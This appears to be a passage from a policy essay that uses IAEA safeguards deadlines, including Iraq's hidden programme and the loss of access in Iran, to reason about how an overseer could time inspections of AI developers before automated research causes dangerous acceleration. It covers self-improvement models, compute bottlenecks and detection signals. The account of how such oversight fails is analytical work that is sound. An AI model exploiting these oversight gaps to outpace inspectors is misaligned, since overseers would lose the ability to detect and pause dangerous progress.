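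Monthly visits would probably have revealed the missing fuel before Iraq had a weapon. Iraq still had to develop much of what the IAEA's definition of conversion time assumes is ready, and experts later doubted that it could have finished by April. The agency's cautious assumptions would have left a margin of time there. It is less clear that the risk of exposure would have deterred Iraq, which was already under sanctions and facing an invasion force.

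Iraq had also built a much larger programme that inspectors didn't know about. After the war, the Security Council gave the IAEA wide powers to search the country, and its inspectors found that Iraq had been trying for years to enrich uranium with electromagnetic separators and centrifuges at sites it had never declared as enrichment plants. Some of the research had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors didn't visit. Safeguards may have encouraged Iraq to take this slower, secret route, since it spent heavily on it and left its declared fuel alone for years. But inspections of the declared reactors, however frequent, would not have revealed the other sites.

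### Different targets for each state

The discovery in Iraq led the IAEA to look for undeclared activities as well as missing material. In 1993 it began a programme to strengthen safeguards, which produced the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. In 1999 it concluded for the first time that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful use. In states where it had reached this "broader conclusion", it could reduce inspections at some plants below the level set by the Safeguards Criteria.

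The IAEA then developed the "state-level concept", under which planners consider a country's nuclear activities as a whole. They take six factors into account, including the country's technical capabilities, the quality of its own accounting, and its cooperation with inspectors. The IAEA has prepared all new state-level plans this way since 2014.

For a state with a comprehensive agreement, planners begin with acquisition path analysis, in which they list the technically plausible paths to one significant quantity of metal for a weapon. One path might be to divert spent fuel, extract the plutonium at a declared plant, and turn it into metal at a hidden one. The planners don't judge whether the state intends to do any of this, so the method avoids the dispute over intentions that divided American officials and their critics.

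The planners then set targets for detecting each step, such as a required chance of noticing the diversion of one significant quantity within a certain period. Suppose a path takes 90 days, with 10 for moving the fuel, 60 for extracting the plutonium and 20 for making the metal. Counting from the start of each step, inspectors have 90 days to notice the missing fuel, 80 to notice the extraction and 20 to notice the metalwork. If they have an independent 40 per cent chance of detecting each step in time, their chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent.

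The definition of detection time changed when the method did. In the 2001 definition, it was the maximum delay allowed to inspectors. The 2022 definition makes it an estimate of how much time inspectors would have while the state did its work, and planners use that estimate to decide how often to inspect.

The fixed goals seem to survive as a default, though planners can set different targets for a state that has its own plan. The 2022 glossary no longer lists one month, three months and one year among its basic safeguards concepts, and it has no separate entry for the timeliness goal. But its entry on inspection frequency still relates visits to "the IAEA timeliness detection goals for the nuclear material considered". The Safeguards Criteria also remain the main basis for inspections in any state without a state-level plan.

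Setting separate targets for each state makes better use of inspectors. A country with one research reactor and no way to extract plutonium doesn't need the same schedule as one with a large reprocessing industry. But the agency keeps its state-level plans and yearly inspection schedules internal, so outsiders can't compare the targets with the conversion times the way Cochran did with the published goals.

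### Iran's uranium since June 2025

Inspectors need access to meet a deadline, and in Iran they lost it. Before June 2025, they visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. That was far more often than a monthly goal required. On 12 June, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The next day, Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran's nuclear sites, which the United States later joined.

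Inspectors have not been able to verify Iran's stock of enriched uranium since then. It included 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, at up to 60 per cent, which is most of the way to weapon grade. If all of that was at 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran also had 8,599.6 kg of uranium enriched to lower levels. The IAEA doesn't know where any of this material is or what condition it is in.

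The attacks also kept the agency from inspecting a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant shortly before the attacks, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the agency still doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

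In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to Iran and inspected many of the facilities that the attacks had not affected. That month the agency's Board called on Iran to provide information about its enriched uranium "without delay", according to Caspian Post's *IAEA Seeks Full Reengagement with Iran, Says Chief* (2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026, and Iran's nuclear sites were attacked again. In June the Board adopted another resolution, which Israel National News' *IAEA board approves resolution demanding access to Iranian nuclear facilities* (2026) describes as a demand for disclosure and oversight. In September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, 15 months after the finding of non-compliance. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor that month but had no access to the other key sites.

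On 13 November 2026, 17 months after the attacks, the IAEA told its members that it could not conclude that no nuclear material had been diverted. The goal for highly enriched uranium in the 2001 glossary was one month, and even the one-year goal for low enriched uranium had run out in June. Iran may not have diverted anything. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the highly enriched uranium was still near Isfahan. But that is not verification of the stock, and the United States has offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work.

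This was an unusual test, because the attacks damaged the sites and made immediate inspection impossible. The IAEA has called the situation unprecedented. The inspectors also knew at once that they had lost access, and the 2001 glossary already listed denial of access as a possible anomaly. The delay was in responding to the known loss of access.

The response to earlier findings may also have made inspection harder. The Business Times notes that military action against Iran followed IAEA findings in both 2025 and 2026. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks, and it says talks on restarting inspections can't resume while the American president threatens more attacks. Iran's critics can reply that it is legally required to admit inspectors, and that a government with something to hide would give the same reasons. Either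 way, the agency can't inspect the uranium without Iran's consent, because inspectors can't force their way in.

### Conditions for copying the rule

The nuclear record offers little evidence that deadlines deter violations. It shows several ways a reasonable deadline can fail, and an AI overseer could plan for some of them.

An AI agreement would need a deadline for restoring access as well as one for inspections. In the earlier AI example, dangerous acceleration takes 90 days, inspectors come every 46 days, reporting takes 14 days and a pause takes 30. Suppose the developer changes its research just after one visit and refuses to admit the inspectors for the next. The overseer has no findings to analyse, so it can spend the 14 days of reporting time on the dispute. It must then begin the pause, even without proof of a violation, because 46 + 14 + 30 uses all 90 days. If it used the 24-day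 procedure from the 2015 agreement with Iran, the pause would take effect ten days too late.

The overseer would also have to add up activity across sites. Iraq planned to combine stocks of fuel, and its fresh fuel alone amounted to less than a significant quantity. A developer could similarly divide its automated research among several data centres or subsidiaries so that each stayed below the reporting threshold. Applying the threshold to the whole company would prevent this, provided inspectors could find all the sites.

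Setting targets for each developer would reduce the work for inspectors, as setting them for each state does in nuclear safeguards, but the overseer should publish the method and the resulting intervals. Companies may have good reasons to keep details of their models and data centres secret. The number of days between inspections reveals much less, and outsiders need it to judge whether inspections are frequent enough.

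An AI overseer would need the power to look for undeclared systems from the start. The Model Additional Protocol came six years after Iraq's hidden plants were discovered, and it applied only in states that agreed to it. Some of that delay was tolerable because a secret enrichment programme usually takes years. The overseer would have much less time to correct the same mistake if dangerous acceleration took only months.

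## How long automated research would take to become dangerous

Like a nuclear conversion time, the time to dangerous acceleration measures how long the remaining work takes. Many published forecasts instead estimate when a capability will arrive. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor without human help (cited in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Someone who accepts that forecast could still expect dangerous acceleration to follow within weeks, after several years, or never. An overseer needs an estimate of this delay, and first has to decide what event marks its end.

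### Choosing an end point

Under the nuclear rule, a state has finished its work when it has the metal parts of a weapon. Dangerous acceleration of AI research has no such physical sign, so someone has to choose the speed at which safety work and oversight could no longer keep up. Developers have chosen different speeds.

Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with automated research as a plausible cause. In September 2026 the company reported that this had not happened. OpenAI set a higher bar in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. A model would reach the critical level for self-improvement if it produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and kept up that speed for several months. A superhuman research agent would also qualify. An intelligence explosion, meaning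 years of progress in months or less, could involve a similar speed-up or a much larger one.

Full automation is another candidate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that securing and monitoring AI systems would matter much more if they could fully build their own successors. But full automation describes who does the research, not how fast it goes, so it is more useful as the point where an overseer starts counting. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because the difficulty of finding improvements might grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

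The same nine economists propose a stricter test, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. To pass, AI progress would have to keep speeding up even if developers hired nobody and bought no more computing power. The test is precise, but it doesn't measure how fast progress already is. Progress that suddenly became five times faster and then slowly lost speed would fail the test but could still overwhelm the people checking it.

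Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, imagines 10,000 automated researchers, each producing about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Together they would produce roughly a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 people working full-time could read about 100 million words. If oversight required people to read everything, it would fail as soon as the agents started work, whatever the pace of progress, but managers of human researchers don't read every draft either. The comparison shows how much overseers would depend on summaries and automated monitors, but not how fast research could go before those became inadequate.

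### How AI research could speed itself up

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains the feedback with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the efficiency of its software, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. The next doubling is harder because the easy ideas are gone. If it takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress continues but slows down.

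If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. At the same rate of increase, the third doubling takes just over a month, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Mathematically, software would become infinitely good after eight months, though physical limits would stop the improvement at some point. Doublings get faster if each needs less than twice as much work as the last, and slower if each needs more.

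Economists describe this with a number, *r*, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of software then needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, each doubling also provides twice as many researchers, so

time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

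When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table shows how long five and ten doublings would take if the first took three months.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Five doublings (32 times better) | Ten doublings (about 1,000 times better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35 per cent longer | 30 months | 160 months |
| 1 | The same | 15 months | 30 months |
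| 1.5 | 21 per cent shorter | 10 months | 13 months |
| 3 | 37 per cent shorter | 7 months | 8 months |

The value of *r* matters enormously in the long run but less in the first few doublings, which an overseer would have to catch. The length of the first doubling matters just as much. If it took one month instead of three, every time in the table would fall to a third. Eth and Davidson calculate that with a one-month first doubling, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year even if *r* were 0.7, at which each doubling takes longer than the last. Progress could therefore overwhelm an overseer even while it was slowing down.

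They estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months and guess that full automation might cut this to a month or two. Their reason is that the computing power used to train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, perhaps millions within a few years. But the first automated researchers might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Full automation might then bring little extra speed until the researchers needed less computation.

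The answer also depends on the end point. In Anthropic's illustration of normal progress, effective compute grows ninefold a year, doubling about every 3.8 months. Lermen gets almost the same figure by combining doubling times of seven months for computing power and eight months for algorithms. Suppose a doubling of software counts as a doubling of effective compute, hardware stays fixed, and the first doubling takes three months as before.

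| End point | Time to reach it if *r* = 0.7 | Time to reach it if *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress at twice the normal pace | Never | About 5 months |
| Software 32 times better | About 30 months | About 10 months |
| Progress at five times the normal pace | Never | About 11 months |

If *r* is 1.5, an overseer that used Anthropic's end point would have less than half as much time as one that used a fivefold pace. If *r* is 0.7, progress would begin slightly faster than normal and then slow down, so it would reach either pace only with more hardware.

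### Published estimates

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on work by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Epoch's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard class of logic problems. Eth and Davidson conclude that *r* is probably above 1 for AI research. If the first doubling took three months, five doublings would take about 8 to 22 months across the range for image recognition alone.

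Ho and Whitfill (2025) later made similar estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and they consider such numbers weaker than they look. Their central estimates were above 1 for image recognition, language models and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, but the ranges were wide and, taken together, fell on both sides of 1. They measured research effort by counting published papers in each field, but fields borrow from one another. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique that owes much to work on image recognition, which a count of language papers leaves out.

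They also doubt that the underlying model applies. Economists developed it for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, while automation could multiply the number of AI researchers many times within a few years. The model sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so in the model a sudden large increase in their number would produce almost unlimited progress at once, whereas in reality they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

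Forecasts of the interval itself require further assumptions. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of the research organisation Forethought estimated that, once AI had taken over all of the research, there was about a 60 per cent chance that better software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year. They put the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time at about 20 per cent.

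For its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project estimated how long superintelligence would take to arrive once an AI system could do the work of a company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. Its median forecast was about one year, with wide margins of error. Dangerous acceleration would come before superintelligence, so an overseer that trusted this forecast would have to plan for less than a year.

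### Computing power and slow experiments

AI researchers need computing power both to run and to test their ideas. If their number doubles while the hardware stays fixed, each gets half as much computing power for experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending at leading companies. Economists commonly assume that an input's share of spending reflects how much it contributes. On that assumption, doubling the number of researchers on fixed hardware would multiply the effective research effort by only 2^(1/3), an increase of about 26 per cent.

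This divides their estimates of *r* by three, which puts all of them below 1. The central estimate for image recognition would fall from 1.4 to about 0.47. Each doubling would then take 2.2 times as long as the one before, and five doublings would take more than ten years instead of about ten months. An overseer's deadline could therefore depend almost entirely on how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of hardware.

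Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also let experiments and training runs use less computing power, so a fixed stock of hardware could run more of them each year and the shortage would ease as software improved. The data on whether it would ease quickly enough are poor. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In one version of their model, researchers and computing power appeared able to replace each other, but in another, which accounted for how much larger the leading models had become, they did not. Both authors later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which describes the results as inconclusive.

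If neither input can fully replace the other, extra researchers can speed up progress only to a certain point. In a common formula that gives the two inputs equal weight, the ceiling is

greatest possible speed-up = 0.5^(1/*ρ*),

where *ρ* is a negative number that moves further from zero as the inputs become harder to substitute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through the case where *ρ* is −0.2. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress only about 30 times. At −0.5 the ceiling would be four times, and at −1 it would be two.

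A ceiling like this could still allow dangerous acceleration, even if economists can use it to argue that an intelligence explosion is impossible. At 30 times the present speed, a year of software progress would take 12 days, and no inspector could keep up. A ceiling of two would be far more reassuring, since software progress could then reach at most twice its present speed, however many automated researchers a company ran.

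Training also takes time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay before an improvement in AI makes research more productive. Progress can be slow despite strong feedback if this delay is long. If each generation of models doubled the speed of research but took three months to train and put to work, five generations would take at least 15 months, no matter how quickly researchers had ideas. A mandatory waiting period, such as the nine months the AI Futures Project suggested, lengthens this delay.

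Developers have some ways around this that don't require a new model. They can give an existing model better instructions, connect it to better tools or train it a little further. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often helped as much, in particular areas, as training with five times the computing power. An overseer that watched only for large training runs could miss a series of these improvements.

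### Temporary bursts of progress

Automation may speed up some parts of AI research but not others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts" that fade. Suppose a training process has two necessary steps, each using half the computing power. If AI makes one step ten times as efficient, the process needs 55 per cent of the original computing power. Even if that step needed no computing power at all, the process would still need 50 per cent. After the large initial gain, progress would stall until someone improved the other step.

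Tests of AI agents show a similar pattern. Volunteers compete to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, the nonprofit METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement takes people about $2,500 worth of work. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions. Cunningham and colleagues add that the agents found some improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars.

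In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such agents to a robot that picks only the apples it can reach. The comparison suits these agents, but a better model could reach more of the apples. The result therefore shows that spending more on the same agents soon stops helping. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when a company replaces them with better ones, which the feedback loop depends on.

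An acceleration might also be narrow. Agents could become very good at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, without improving much at research that requires judgement. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. An overseer would then see the volume of automated research grow quickly while the models' other abilities, including some of the dangerous ones, grew at about the usual pace. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the acceleration might not stay narrow, because a narrow system could discover a way of learning that improved everything else.

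### The strength of the feedback in 2026

So far these calculations have assumed that AI does all the research. People still do much of it, so the feedback is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three numbers:

return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1.

The authors set the return to research, *r*, at about 1, because algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year while research effort has also tripled. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Each doubling in the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself with *r* at 1, those points must roughly double research effort. The authors calculate that this requires a gain of about 15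 per cent in research productivity for every point.

They then estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that brought engineers no clear benefit. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9 per cent a point, since 1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4. A gain of 15 per cent a point would have made them more than nine times as productive. The authors think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, so they conclude that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration.

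This conclusion depends on how fast algorithms are improving, and the estimates listed in the paper vary widely. The next table repeats the calculation for several of them, with research effort still tripling each year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| Basic training of small models | 1.5 times | 42 per cent |
| Basic training of the largest models | 2.5 times | 18 per cent |
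| Basic training, the authors' choice | 3 times | 15 per cent |
| All stages of development | 10 times | 7 per cent |

A gain of 9 per cent a point would already be enough on the highest estimate, but on the lowest the feedback would have to become several times stronger. Research effort may also be growing faster than assumed, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

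The authors think the gain per point has already been rising, and they expect it to keep rising as models take over more of the work. Two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calculation "very loose" in a research note published by METR (2026). They don't find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Even if feedback is weak, progress could speed up for other reasons. The test for self-sustaining acceleration holds staff and computing power fixed, but companies are adding both. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and the chips help produce better models. A developer could reach Anthropic's doubling partly in this way. An overseer therefore can't treat a result below the threshold as proof that it has plenty of time.

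### Why a fixed deadline expires

Suppose that an overseer settles on an estimate despite all this. It decides that dangerous acceleration would follow 12 months after its chosen trigger if research continued at today's pace. With 44 days for reporting and response, as in the earlier examples, inspections could be 321 days apart. If research becomes *m* times as fast, the developer gets through the same steps in a fraction of the time, while the overseer's own procedures take as long as before:

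longest time between inspections = 365/*m* − 44 days.

| Pace of research compared with today | Time to dangerous acceleration | Longest time between inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 365 days | 321 days |
| Twice as fast | 182 days | 138 days |
| Four times as fast | 91 days | 47 days |
| 8.3 times as fast | 44 days | None |

At four times today's pace, an overseer that still inspected every 321 days might not bring about a pause until day 365, nine months too late. At 8.3 times, even an overseer that noticed the change immediately would have no time to spare. Three years of progress in one year, an average of three times today's pace, would leave 77 days between inspections. Ten years of progress in one year would leave no time between them, and Davidson and Houlden estimated a probability of about 20 per cent for progress at least that fast once AI does all the research.

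Research may also speed up after the trigger. If the pace doubled every six months, the developer would complete 12 months' worth of progress, measured at today's pace, in about seven and a half months. Inspections would then have to be about 185 days apart from the beginning, not 321. Even if the overseer recalculated correctly for each new developer that reached the trigger, it would run out of workable schedules after about 18 months, when the pace would pass 8.3 times its starting level.

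An AI deadline could go out of date much sooner than the one for low enriched uranium did, so an overseer would need to measure the pace of research regularly and have a rule for shortening the interval when research sped up. Faster procedures would also help a great deal. If reporting and response took ten days instead of 44, inspections could still give enough warning until research was about 36 times as fast as today.

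## How quickly research automation can be detected

In the 90-day example, the overseer needs 30 days to bring about a pause, so it has to learn of a change within 60 days. Some signs of research automation appear within days, while others take most of a year. An overseer that relied on the slow signs could find out too late even if every report arrived on time.

### Early, current and late signals

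Capability tests give the earliest notice, because they show what a model could do before a developer relies on it for research. Measures of use, such as the share of computing power that goes to a company's own AI agents, show how far automation has gone. Measures of effect, such as the pace at which models improve, can confirm that automation has made a difference only once the difference is large enough to see.

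Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics of research automation and discuss how feasible and commercially sensitive each one is. The table lists eight that could help with a deadline. The times in the last two columns are rough and illustrative.

| Signal | Kind | Who holds the data | How often someone could collect it | When it becomes informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research skills | Capability | Developer, outside testers | With each new model | Within weeks |
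| Lists of what agents may do without approval | Use | Developer | Whenever the rules change | At once, if staff follow the rules |
| Distribution of computing power | Use | Developer | Daily | Within weeks |
| How researchers spend their time | Use | Developer | Daily, with tracking software | After one or two months |
| AI's part in major decisions | Use | Developer's managers | With each decision | After several months, because such decisions are rare |
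| Computing power as a share of research spending | Use | Developer's accountants | Monthly | After one or two quarters |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Effect | Developer | Monthly | Months later, as faults come to light |
| Computing power needed for a given test score | Effect | Developer, partly outside researchers | With each new model | After six months or more |

The distribution of computing power is probably the best basis for a deadline. Developers already track it closely to control costs, and company growth alone can't easily explain a shift from serving customers to running internal agents. But competitors could also learn a great deal from this information, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report it to governments in confidence, possibly as a total for the whole industry. An industry total would be of little use for detection, because if one of five equally large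 companies raised the share of computing power used by its own agents by 20 percentage points, the industry figure would rise by only four points.

Counting researchers, another of the 14 metrics, could mislead an overseer who expects automation to lead to job cuts. A company that automates its research might need fewer people, but Chan and colleagues warn that the number could stay high, or even rise, as long as some necessary task still requires a human. Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, according to Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, even though Claude was by then writing over 90 per cent of contributions to the company's code.

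By the same reasoning, every measure of use has a weakness. Suppose that agents do 96 per cent of a developer's research, and people do the remaining 4 per cent by deciding which directions to pursue. The speed of those decisions limits the pace of research. If the developer then automates the decisions too, the measure rises by only four percentage points, but the pace of research could jump. Chan and colleagues describe this possibility and acknowledge that many of their metrics record automation that has already happened. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), likewise concludes that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

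### When tests run out of hard tasks

Researchers disagree about whether capability tests give early warning of research automation. Chan and colleagues treat them as leading indicators, while Bodkin and colleagues count them among "lagging proxies" for automation that has already happened. A test gives advance warning only if the developer runs it before its staff start using the model. If staff use an unfinished model for research during testing, the test results may arrive at the same time as the first effects on research.

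A test must contain tasks that the best models can't yet do. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. By May 2026, METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. If an overseer's trigger were a horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, and horizons doubled every four months, a model at 16 hours would reach the trigger in just over five months. The test could not reliably show whether it had.

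Harder tasks would solve this problem for a while, but they are slow to prepare. If a task takes a person a week, the testers must pay an expert for a week of work to get each human result for comparison. Most existing tests also concern software engineering, because programs are easier to score than choices of research topic. An overseer could therefore have good early warning of automated coding but very little warning of automated research judgement.

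### Anthropic's index from February to August

Anthropic published a prototype index of research automation on 17 September 2026. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August. It did not reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

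How soon an overseer could have noticed this rise depends on how the share grew between those months. It may have grown steadily, by about four percentage points a month, or by about 72 per cent a month, slowly at first and then very fast. Suppose the February figure was exactly 1 per cent, an overseer wanted to know when the share passed 10 per cent, and each report appeared on the 17th of the following month, as the August one did. The share would have passed 10 per cent around 20 April on the steady path and around 22 June on the accelerating path.

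| Reports cover | Overseer learns of it, steady path | Overseer learns of it, accelerating path |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | 17 June (58 days later) | 17 August (56 days later) |
| February, May and August | 17 June (58 days later) | 17 September (87 days later) |
| February and August | 17 September (150 days later) | 17 September (87 days later) |

Only monthly reports meet the 60-day limit on both paths, and they leave almost no margin. If the share had passed 10 per cent just after the middle of a month, the overseer would have waited about 62 days. Quarterly reports meet the limit on the steady path only because May happened to be a reporting month. If they had covered March, June and September instead, the delays would have been 88 and 117 days.

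Another measurement would help to show which path the company is on. The figure for October would be 34 per cent on the steady path and 77 per cent on the accelerating one. Anthropic plans to publish the figures regularly, according to Mint, but EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*, dated 17 October, still cited the August figure.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings, as the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) describes in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 model development tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

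Using a model as the grader makes frequent measurements easy, since nobody has to interview hundreds of engineers every month. But the result is sensitive to small grading errors because the boundary between "collaborates" and "leads" is vague. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64 per cent was at AL3. If the grader had placed one in ten of those AL3 tasks a level too low, the true share for AL4 would have been about 32 per cent. A constant error would distort the trend less than the share itself. But if Anthropic replaced the grader with a newer model, an overseer couldn't tell how much of the next change came from the new grader. People could check this by rating a random sample of tasks themselves each time.

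### How long companies took to publish

Three other changes in 2026 show how long the public can wait for information that a company already has. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports the first, and Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* gives the month it happened. Rai reports the change in spending from Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides the figures for OpenAI.

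| Change | When it happened | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at Anthropic worked more hours than its staff | March | 16 October | About seven months |
| Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at list prices, cost more than its staff | April | Early November | Six to seven months |
| Agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for more hours than its staff worked | June or later | 6 September | Up to three months |

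These delays were long mainly because the companies chose when to publish. Developers already have records of their payroll and of how long their agents run, so an overseer with a right to see those records could have had the figures within days. For these measures, a legal duty to report would shorten the detection lag far more than better instruments would.

Such figures are quick to collect but easy to misread. By August, Anthropic employees' interactive agents were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. Business Today reports that agents spend around 80 per cent of a session waiting for human input. If the sixfold figure includes this waiting, agents were active for only about 1.2 hours for every hour of human work. The spending figure is also easy to misread, because a company doesn't pay list prices for its own product and the figure leaves out staff pay in shares.

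An overseer would have to decide in advance which figure requires action. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed levels at which its published metrics would trigger limits. If Anthropic had reported in June that Claude led 14 per cent of its research, readers would not have known whether that figure required a response.

### Why the signals disagree

In its September publication, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

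An independent test two months earlier had produced contrary evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from work that scientists had not yet published. The agents wrote a paper on each of two questions, and the scientists who had done the original research rejected both papers.

These findings are compatible because the tasks were different. Under OpenAI's definition, a person has already specified the task. An agent that answers an open research question must also decide which experiments would answer it and whether the results are convincing. Anthropic describes the same division in its own work, where Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals. OpenAI also found that very little of its agents' output was high-level planning.

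The evidence on each side has limits. Two papers are a very small sample, and their failure shows little about the next generation of models. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether its agents had succeeded, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Over the previous six months, more than half of even the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

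An overseer would have raised an alarm during the summer if it had watched only the number of agents, but not if it had watched only open-ended research. The intervention rate falls between these two measures and may be the most useful of those OpenAI reports. If agents start to finish long tasks without help, researchers' time no longer limits how many tasks a company can run at once. But as Bodkin and colleagues point out, the rate doesn't show whether researchers understand the code agents write or only react to its output and failures.

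### Waiting for progress to speed up

Measures of effect come closest to measuring the danger itself, which is the pace of progress, but they are also the slowest to reveal it. Suppose a developer releases a model every three months, and its models' scores on some index normally rise by 15 points a year. Each score has a typical error of two points, so the difference between two scores has a typical error of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points. To be reasonably sure of an acceleration, an overseer would wait for a gain of at least twice that, or 5.7 points, above the normal trend.

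If the pace doubles, the next model is only 3.75 points above the trend, which could be chance. The one after it is 7.5 points above, which is enough for the overseer to confirm the doubling, but this takes six months, three times the 60 days it has. More accurate tests would help, but the overseer would still have to wait for at least one new model.

An actual attempt to detect faster progress took longer. In September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. METR studied the company's pace with inside access between 12 August and 29 October. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed about 80 per cent of the improvement to the use of AI in research and development,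 though that share is also very uncertain.

A year after the faster period began, an expert group with unusual access still couldn't establish whether the pace had doubled, which is the threshold in Anthropic's policy. METR said the estimate may be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress before the comparison period may have been unusually slow. It also said the estimate could prove too low if Anthropic automates more of its research.

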